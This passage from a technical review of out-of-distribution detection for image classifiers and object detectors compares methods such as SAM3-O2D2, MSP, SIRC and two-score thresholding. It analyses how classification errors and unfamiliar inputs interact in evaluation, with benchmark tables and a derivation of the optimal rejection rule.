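The researchers tested this with the object detector Deformable DETR, trained on everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) or driving scenes (BDD100K). The OOD images came from MS-COCO and OpenImages and were chosen to contain none of the ID classes. RONIN was the strongest earlier method that needs no training.

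| ID data | OOD data | RONIN, AUROC | RONIN, FPR95 | SAM3-O2D2, AUROC | SAM3-O2D2, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | MS-COCO | 92.3% | 25.4% | 97.5% | 6.6% |
| Pascal VOC | OpenImages | 93.1% | 18.9% | 94.6% | 16.5% |
| BDD100K | MS-COCO | 92.9% | 26.0% | 98.5% | 4.6% |
| BDD100K | OpenImages | 91.9% | 23.3% | 98.4% | 5.0% |

SAM3-O2D2 takes about 0.1 seconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 0.48 for the fastest version of RONIN. Both methods can assess only the objects that the detector finds, and it found none in 37% to 76% of the OOD images, depending on the datasets.

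In a more realistic test, where ID and OOD objects could appear in the same photograph, SAM3-O2D2 had an FPR95 of 16.2%, compared with 51.2% for RONIN. The overlap rule prevents a cow elsewhere in the picture from confirming an elephant labelled "cow". Without the rule, the FPR95 of SAM3-O2D2 was 20.6%.

#### When the detector's label is wrong

The detector's label for an OOD object is always wrong, and SAM3-O2D2 relies on SAM 3 not finding an object of that class in the same place. The method fails if both models make the same mistake. In one photograph, the detector labelled a pineapple "potted plant" and SAM 3 also found a potted plant there, so the method accepted the pineapple as in-distribution.

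A wrong label usually causes an ID object to be rejected. If the detector labels a cow as a horse, SAM 3 looks for a horse and finds none. Görnhardt and colleagues used Pascal VOC as the ID data and set the threshold to reject 5.00% of the ID detections. They traced 4.73 of those 5.00 percentage points to detector errors, either wrong classes or boxes around nothing. The other 0.27 points were real, correctly labelled objects that SAM 3 failed to confirm.

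The researchers see a possible advantage in this, since it may be useful to catch wrong labels too. But the more realistic test does not measure how the method handles them, because it leaves out ID objects with wrong labels.

### How many mistakes would cancel the benefit

The split AUROC gives a simple way to weigh the two sides. Suppose that using the predicted class raises the AUROC by g points for correctly classified ID inputs and lowers it by h points for misclassified ones. If the classifier gets a share e of the ID inputs wrong, the overall change is

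(1 − e)g − eh

which is zero when e = g / (g + h). With a gain of 2 points and a loss of 10, the benefit disappears at an error rate of about 17%. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 5% errors would still benefit, but all 56 ImageNet classifiers in the study by Krumpl and colleagues make more mistakes than that. If the loss were 30 points, the limit would be about 6%. If misclassified inputs lost nothing, there would be no limit.

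The main experiments on class-wise thresholds, DCAC, CLIPScope and SAM3-O2D2 don't measure g and h, so the break-even points are unknown. The overall results set a rough bound for DCAC. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24% of ImageNet images, and DCAC still improved ASH-S on such a network. At that error rate, any harm to misclassified inputs was therefore probably smaller than the total gain.

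For a method that checks the label, we can estimate the limit by assuming an ideal check. Suppose it confirms every correctly labelled ID object and gives wrongly labelled ones the same scores as OOD objects. The AUROC is then 1 − e/2. The FPR95 is zero as long as e is at most 5%, because the detector can reject all the wrongly labelled objects and still accept 95% of the total. Above that, it has to accept some of them, and the same share of OOD objects passes:

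FPR95 = (e − 0.05) / e

At an error rate of 10%, the FPR95 is already 50%, although the AUROC is still 95%.

The energy score, applied to CLIP's features for the cropped objects, doesn't use the detector's label. With Pascal VOC and MS-COCO, it had an AUROC of 90.3% and an FPR95 of 29.5%. If wrong labels didn't change these figures, the energy score would start to outperform the ideal check at an error rate of about 19% by AUROC, but at only 7% by FPR95. The detector in the SAM3-O2D2 test was not far from 7%, since at least 4.73% of the ID detections were errors.

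It would take little work to test how wrong predicted classes affect class-wise thresholds. A researcher could keep the images, scores and thresholds fixed, replace a growing share of the correct predicted classes with the runner-up, and record when one common threshold becomes better. The same change should make little difference to DCAC, because its comparison with the cached images does not depend on the test image's label.

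## Rejecting classification errors and unfamiliar inputs together

SAM3-O2D2 usually rejects an ID object when its predicted label is wrong. Whether this is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. If cows are among the trained classes and a cow is labelled a horse, a detector meant to catch only unfamiliar inputs should accept the cow, while one meant to stop wrong answers should reject it. MSP tends to give misclassified inputs low scores, which is useful only for the second purpose.

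### What a detector should reject

One reason to reject only unfamiliar inputs is that errors and new classes need different responses. Someone who knows dogs can correct a boxer mislabelled as a bullmastiff, whereas a wolf may require a new class and new training images. With a single alarm for both, the user can't tell which response is needed. The split AUROC also reflects the aim of rejecting only unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, acknowledge the usual argument for keeping the two kinds of uncertainty apart, but reply that mixing them up may do no harm if the system will reject both.

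Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, argue that the usual benchmarks wrongly reward detectors for accepting images that the classifier gets wrong, because they count every validation image as ID. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the FPR95 of MSP was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's when every validation image counted as ID, but 16.55% better when only correctly classified images did. Both comparisons used the same classifier, scores and OOD images.

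The formula for GradNorm helps explain the reversal. GradNorm measures how strongly an input would change the last layer's weights if the network were trained to give that input equal probabilities for all K classes. The gradient for class j and feature i is (pⱼ − 1/K)zᵢ, and adding up the absolute values gives

GradNorm = ‖z‖₁ · Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/K|

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the features. This is a pooled score. With a thousand classes, the second factor is 1.998 if one class has all the probability and 1.996 if two classes share it equally. A dog that could be a boxer or a bullmastiff therefore loses half its MSP but only 0.1% of its GradNorm. This is an advantage if the detector should accept the dog anyway, and a disadvantage if it should notice that the label is doubtful.

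Zhu and colleagues compared nine detectors on 45 classifiers. They set each threshold to accept 95% or 99% of the correctly classified training images, and counted an error whenever a detector rejected a correct prediction or accepted a wrong one. Four of the eight test sets contained new classes, and the other four contained images of ImageNet classes, including corrupted images and artistic renditions. No detector consistently beat MSP by a significant margin. With VGG19, an older convolutional network, the average error at the 99% threshold was 31.8% for MSP, 34.1% for the energy score and 52.6% for GradNorm. At the 95% threshold, the energy score had a slightly lower average error than MSP (21.3% against 21.8%).

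The comparison may be unfair to distance scores. On VGG19, the nearest-neighbour score accepted at least 98.5% of the images in each of the four sets with new classes. It did far better in the other studies, so the network or the implementation may be responsible for the poor result.

#### A different right answer for each classifier

*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposed a similar "model-specific" framework, in which a detector should accept every input the deployed classifier labels correctly and reject everything else. The detector should always reject inputs from new classes, but whether it should accept a familiar class in an unfamiliar style depends on the classifier. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36.2% of the artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, while CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder correctly labelled 60.6%. A detector for the ordinary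 network should therefore reject many renditions that a detector for CLIP should accept.

Neither accepting nor rejecting all the renditions would work well. With the usual threshold, MSP accepted 92.3% of them for the CLIP model. The model labeled only 60.6% of all the renditions correctly, so at least 31.7% were accepted with a wrong label.

Averly and Chao chose thresholds that accept 95% of the correctly classified ID inputs instead of 95% of all ID inputs. Misclassified inputs tend to have lower scores, so leaving them out raises the threshold. All five detectors then accepted fewer inputs from new classes. MSP improved the most, but it only caught up with the other detectors on a ResNet-50, a smaller change than the reversal Zhu and colleagues found. MSP was the best score for catching misclassified ID inputs on every classifier, but the best score for detecting new classes varied.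 GradNorm became worse at both tasks as the classifiers became more accurate.

A practical drawback of the framework is that the inputs a detector should reject depend on the classifier, so two detectors tested with different classifiers should reject different inputs even on the same images.

### How better OOD detection can let more errors through

A detector can become better at separating ID from OOD inputs by giving misclassified ID inputs higher scores. Xia and Bouganis show this with a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using iNaturalist photographs as the OOD data. The energy score separated ID inputs as a whole from OOD inputs better than MSP did, but it was no better at separating correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs. Its advantage came from giving misclassified inputs scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which is harmful if the detector should also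 catch errors.

In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu and colleagues measured this harm without any OOD inputs. The table gives the AUROC for separating a ResNet-110's correctly classified test images from its misclassified ones. ODIN softens the softmax and slightly alters the image before taking the largest probability.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.1% | 84.9% |
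| Maximum logit | 85.0% | 77.7% |
| Energy score | 84.7% | 76.8% |
| ReAct | 79.9% | 74.9% |
| ODIN | 79.5% | 69.0% |

MSP also came first on two other types of network. The maximum logit selects a class, as MSP does, but it performs almost as poorly here as the energy score. To catch errors, a score must therefore also reflect how close the competing classes are, and a single logit, unlike softmax, does not.

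Zhu and colleagues explain the conflict with two classes whose inputs follow bell curves along a line. Errors occur between the two curves, where the classes are about equally likely, and MSP works in this region. OOD inputs can also lie there, but they can lie beyond either curve as well, where MSP fails because the nearer class has a probability close to one.

### The optimal rule

Rejecting misclassified inputs and rejecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are special cases of one rule. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives this rule by assigning a penalty to each type of mistake. The penalty is a for rejecting an in-distribution (ID) input, b for accepting an OOD input, and 1 − a − b for accepting a misclassified ID input. Making the penalties sum to one only fixes their scale. The penalties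 also reflect how common OOD inputs are, so b is smaller when OOD inputs are rarer.

Let m be the highest class probability for an input x, assuming that x is ID. As before, p(x|i) and p(x|o) are the densities of ID and OOD inputs. If the system accepts x, the expected cost is

(1 − a − b) · p(x|i) · (1 − m) + b · p(x|o)

If it rejects x, the expected cost is a · p(x|i). Dividing both by p(x|i) shows that it should reject x when

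(1 − a − b)(1 − m) + b · p(x|o)/p(x|i) > a

The first term penalizes likely classification errors, and the second penalizes likely OOD inputs. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the penalty for a classification error is also 0.4. The next table applies the rule to three invented inputs.

| Input | Highest class probability | OOD density / ID density | Error term | OOD term | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
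| Ambiguous ID | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | Reject |
| Clear ID | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | Accept |
| Confident OOD | 0.99 | 5 | 0.004 | 2.00 | 2.0 | Reject |

The error term alone cannot reject the confident OOD input without also rejecting the clear ID input, because it is lower for the OOD input. The OOD term alone cannot distinguish the ambiguous input from the clear one, because it has the same value for both.

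If accepting OOD inputs carries no penalty (b = 0), the rule rejects x when 1 − m exceeds a/(1 − a). This is Chow's rule, a classic result on when a classifier should abstain, and it thresholds the true probability that MSP estimates. If classification errors carry no penalty (a + b = 1), the rule depends only on the density ratio. That ratio doesn't involve any class, which is the formal argument for a class-independent score. With a still at 0.2, b is 0.8, and the rule rejects inputs whose density ratio exceeds 0.25. It accepts the ambiguous ID input even though the label has an even chance of being wrong.

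In general, the optimal rule uses the predicted class only to estimate how likely that class is to be wrong, not to judge whether an input is unfamiliar.

The score q·m, from the earlier discussion of "unknown" classes, is optimal in another special case, where a wrong answer carries the same penalty for ID and OOD inputs and rejecting any input carries a fixed penalty. The system should then accept an input when its prediction is likely enough to be correct. That probability is q·m, where q is the probability that the input is ID and m is the highest class probability. The value of q must reflect how common OOD inputs are in use, not just in the training data.

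#### What MSP leaves out

The optimal rule also shows why MSP can fail even with perfect class probabilities. Suppose a classifier learns nine of ten classes and then receives inputs from all ten. If u is the probability that x belongs to the missing class, the classifier's probability for a known class is

p(class | x, known) = p(class | x) / (1 − u)

When the nine known classes are equally likely, each gets a probability of 1/9, whether u is 1% or 99%. MSP is the same in both cases, so no threshold on it can separate them. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that decisions based on MSP can be arbitrarily bad as a result. They add that the maximum logit can also fail, because it contains no information about the OOD distribution either.

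They also show that the optimal decision can be to reject an input because its MSP is too high. A high value of u inflates the probabilities of the known classes, and the rule rejects inputs for which the inflation is large. The threshold differs from input to input, and an ordinary detector can't use it without knowing u.

### Combining a softmax score with a feature score

The density ratio is hard to estimate without OOD data, although a binary classifier can learn it from suitable outliers. Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC) avoids this problem by combining a softmax score with a feature score that needs only ID data. Xia and Bouganis use MSP or negative entropy as the softmax score, and either the sum of the absolute feature values or the negative residual as the feature score. Neither feature score uses the predicted class, and the researchers don't expect either to reveal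 classification errors.

Let h be the number of standard deviations by which an input's feature score lies above the average for ID data. With MSP and the default settings, SIRC is

s(x) = −(1 − MSP) · (1 + exp(−(h + 3)))

For a typical ID input, h is 0 and the second factor is 1.05. SIRC therefore ranks such inputs almost exactly as MSP does, which preserves MSP's ability to catch errors. The factor rises to 2 at h = −3 and to about 21 at h = −6, so unusual features count heavily against an input.

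| Input | MSP | h | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boxer | 0.98 | 0 | −0.021 |
| Ambiguous dog | 0.50 | 0 | −0.525 |
| Aeroplane | 0.98 | −6 | −0.422 |
| Very confident aeroplane | 0.999 | −6 | −0.021 |

A threshold of −0.3 accepts the boxer and rejects both the ambiguous dog and the first aeroplane. But the second aeroplane gets the same score as the boxer. Because SIRC multiplies its two terms, an MSP close to one can cancel even strong evidence from the features. The optimal rule adds the terms instead, so high confidence in a class can't offset a high density ratio.

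Simpler combinations have other problems. Adding a multiple of the feature score to MSP, as ViM does with its residual and the energy score, improves OOD detection but makes it harder to separate correct predictions from errors. Multiplying the two scores directly, as GradNorm does with its two factors, makes the ranking depend on where the feature score's zero point is. SIRC avoids this by measuring the feature score relative to its ID average.

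#### Testing the additive rule

Narasimhan and colleagues built a detector that follows the optimal rule more closely. It replaces m with an existing softmax score and the ratio of ID to OOD density with an existing feature score. They tested it on equal numbers of ID and OOD images and penalized accepted OOD inputs three times as heavily as accepted errors. The table gives the average penalty (lower is better) over a range of rejection rates, with ImageNet as the ID data.

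| Detector | Faces | iNaturalist | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.195 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with the residual | 0.178 | 0.175 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Additive rule with the residual | 0.145 | 0.162 | 0.252 | 0.378 |
| Additive rule with the sum of absolute features | 0.337 | 0.219 | 0.270 | 0.333 |

With the residual, the additive rule was best on five of the eight OOD sets in the full test but worse than MSP on the other three. With the sum of absolute features, it was worse than MSP on all eight. Narasimhan and colleagues explain that the feature scores do not detect some of these OOD sets very well. The scale of the scores may also matter, because the optimal form of the rule helps only if its inputs resemble the quantities they replace. Neither score is a real density ratio, so adding it to a probability can give it far too much or too little weight.

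They also estimated the density ratio with a binary classifier trained on labelled ID images and an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and only 10% OOD images in the mixture, this version performed best on five of seven OOD sets when the mixture and the test used the same kind of OOD image. When the kinds differed, the versions that used no OOD data were often better.

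### Two scores with separate thresholds

A developer can also keep the two scores separate. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, accept a prediction only if an OOD score and a confidence score each reach their own threshold. They use MSP as the confidence score and try many existing detectors as the OOD score. They also introduce two measures of how well a pair of scores works.

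The first, DS-F1 (DS stands for double scoring), uses two proportions. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID and correctly classified. Recall is the number of these inputs divided by the number of all ID inputs. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct accepted / (all ID + all accepted)

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Suppose a system receives 100 ID inputs and accepts 70 correctly classified ones, 5 misclassified ones and 5 OOD inputs. Its F1 is 140/180, or 78%. If ten times as many OOD inputs arrive and the system accepts 50 of them, F1 falls to 62% although the detector is no worse. The measure also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Even a perfect detector can't exceed 87.2% with a classifier that is 77.32% accurate, because it can't correct wrong predictions.

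The second measure, DS-AURC, averages risk over all levels of coverage. Coverage is the share of ID inputs that the system accepts, and risk is the share of accepted inputs that are OOD or misclassified. The risk at each level of coverage is the lowest that any pair of thresholds achieves. With only one score, DS-AURC reduces to the ordinary area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

The pairs can't do worse than either score alone on these measures, since setting one threshold low enough to accept everything leaves a single-score detector. The finding that two scores consistently beat one therefore partly follows from how the measures are defined, and the size of the improvement is more informative.

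#### Results on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. They chose each detector's settings using validation images, including OOD ones. For ImageNet, the near OOD data came from SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far OOD data came from iNaturalist, textures and OpenImages. The table gives the average risk in per cent, which is AURC when one score is used and DS-AURC when two are used.

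| Score or pair of scores | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 20.3 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| Energy score | 20.6 | 34.6 | 35.6 | 21.4 |
| GradNorm | 32.2 | 51.9 | 53.2 | 45.4 |
| SIRC (MSP and sum of absolute features) | 19.9 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 10.2 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis distance | 20.2 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 7.7 |
| MSP and nearest neighbours | 19.7 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
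| MSP and GRAM | 20.1 | 31.3 | 24.1 | 9.7 |

A second score helped mainly with far OOD inputs. For near OOD inputs, DS-F1 rose only from 67.4% to at most 67.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 70.6% to at most 70.7% on ImageNet. SIRC, which Xia and Bouganis had developed and tested on convolutional networks, improved on MSP with the ResNet but not with the transformer.

GRAM alone had an average risk of 54.9% on far CIFAR-100 inputs, much worse than MSP, but combining the two gave the best result in the table. A score that can't rank correct predictions above errors can still provide information about OOD inputs that MSP lacks. A score that complements MSP also doesn't have to be class-independent, since GRAM is class-selected.

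The far results on CIFAR-100 are worse than the near ones, which seems odd if far inputs are easier to detect. A likely reason is that the two tests use different numbers of OOD images, because the risk rises with that number even if the detector accepts the same share of them. Li and colleagues instead suggest that researchers have made less progress on near inputs, but that would explain worse near results.

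#### Choosing the thresholds

Both measures use thresholds chosen with knowledge of the test data that a developer doesn't have. Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate test, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data throughout. They chose thresholds for MSP and ReAct using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then applied the same thresholds with handwritten digits as the OOD data.

| Detector | F1 with thresholds from validation | F1 with the best thresholds for the test |
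|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| ReAct | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| MSP and ReAct | 26.0% | 31.9% |

Using two scores was still better than using one by 1.1 points. But choosing the thresholds on different OOD data worsened the two-score result by 5.9 points, far more than the second score had improved it. The researchers call threshold selection an open problem and suggest generating artificial images for it.

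They also argue that a single score can hardly handle both errors and OOD inputs. This is true of the existing scores they tested, but not in principle, because the optimal rule compares one number with one threshold. Two separate thresholds can't reproduce that rule. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the rule accepts an input with a highest class probability of 0.60 and a density ratio of 0, and also one with a probability of 1.00 and a ratio of 0.4. Any two thresholds that accept both inputs must also accept one with a probability of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.4, which the rule rejects because the sum is 0.32. With separate thresholds, however, a developer need not put the scores on a common scale.

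#### Training for both aims

Training can improve one kind of detection while worsening the other. In the same study, CutMix slightly raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 and improved detection of handwritten digits as unfamiliar inputs, but made it harder to tell correct predictions from errors. CutMix did worse than ordinary training on the joint measure, raising MSP's average risk from 20.2% to 25.8% on near inputs and from 36.8% to 42.7% on far ones.

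Li and colleagues propose SURE+, a training recipe that uses the original images, blended images, and images mixed with other patterns. It also favours solutions for which small changes in the network's weights hardly affect the loss, and keeps a running average of the weights to stabilise the predictions. SURE+ builds on SURE, an earlier recipe for catching classification errors, but removes two of its components.

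On CIFAR-100, SURE+ raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With MSP as the only score, it lowered the average risk to 17.3% for near OOD inputs and 31.4% for far ones. For near inputs, this was a much larger improvement than adding any second score to the ordinary classifier. Part of the improvement came from higher accuracy. DS-F1 rose by 3.3 points, while the highest DS-F1 a perfect detector could reach rose by 2.7.

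The researchers also fine-tuned DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, on ImageNet. SURE+ raised the model's accuracy from 86.9% to 88.5% and lowered the average risk for MSP from 16.8% to 15.6% on near-OOD inputs and from 4.8% to 3.8% on far-OOD inputs. But the lowest near-OOD risk, 14.0%, came from combining MSP with the Mahalanobis distance after training with PixMix, a simpler method that mixes images with complex patterns. The best pair of scores with SURE+ reached 14.5%.
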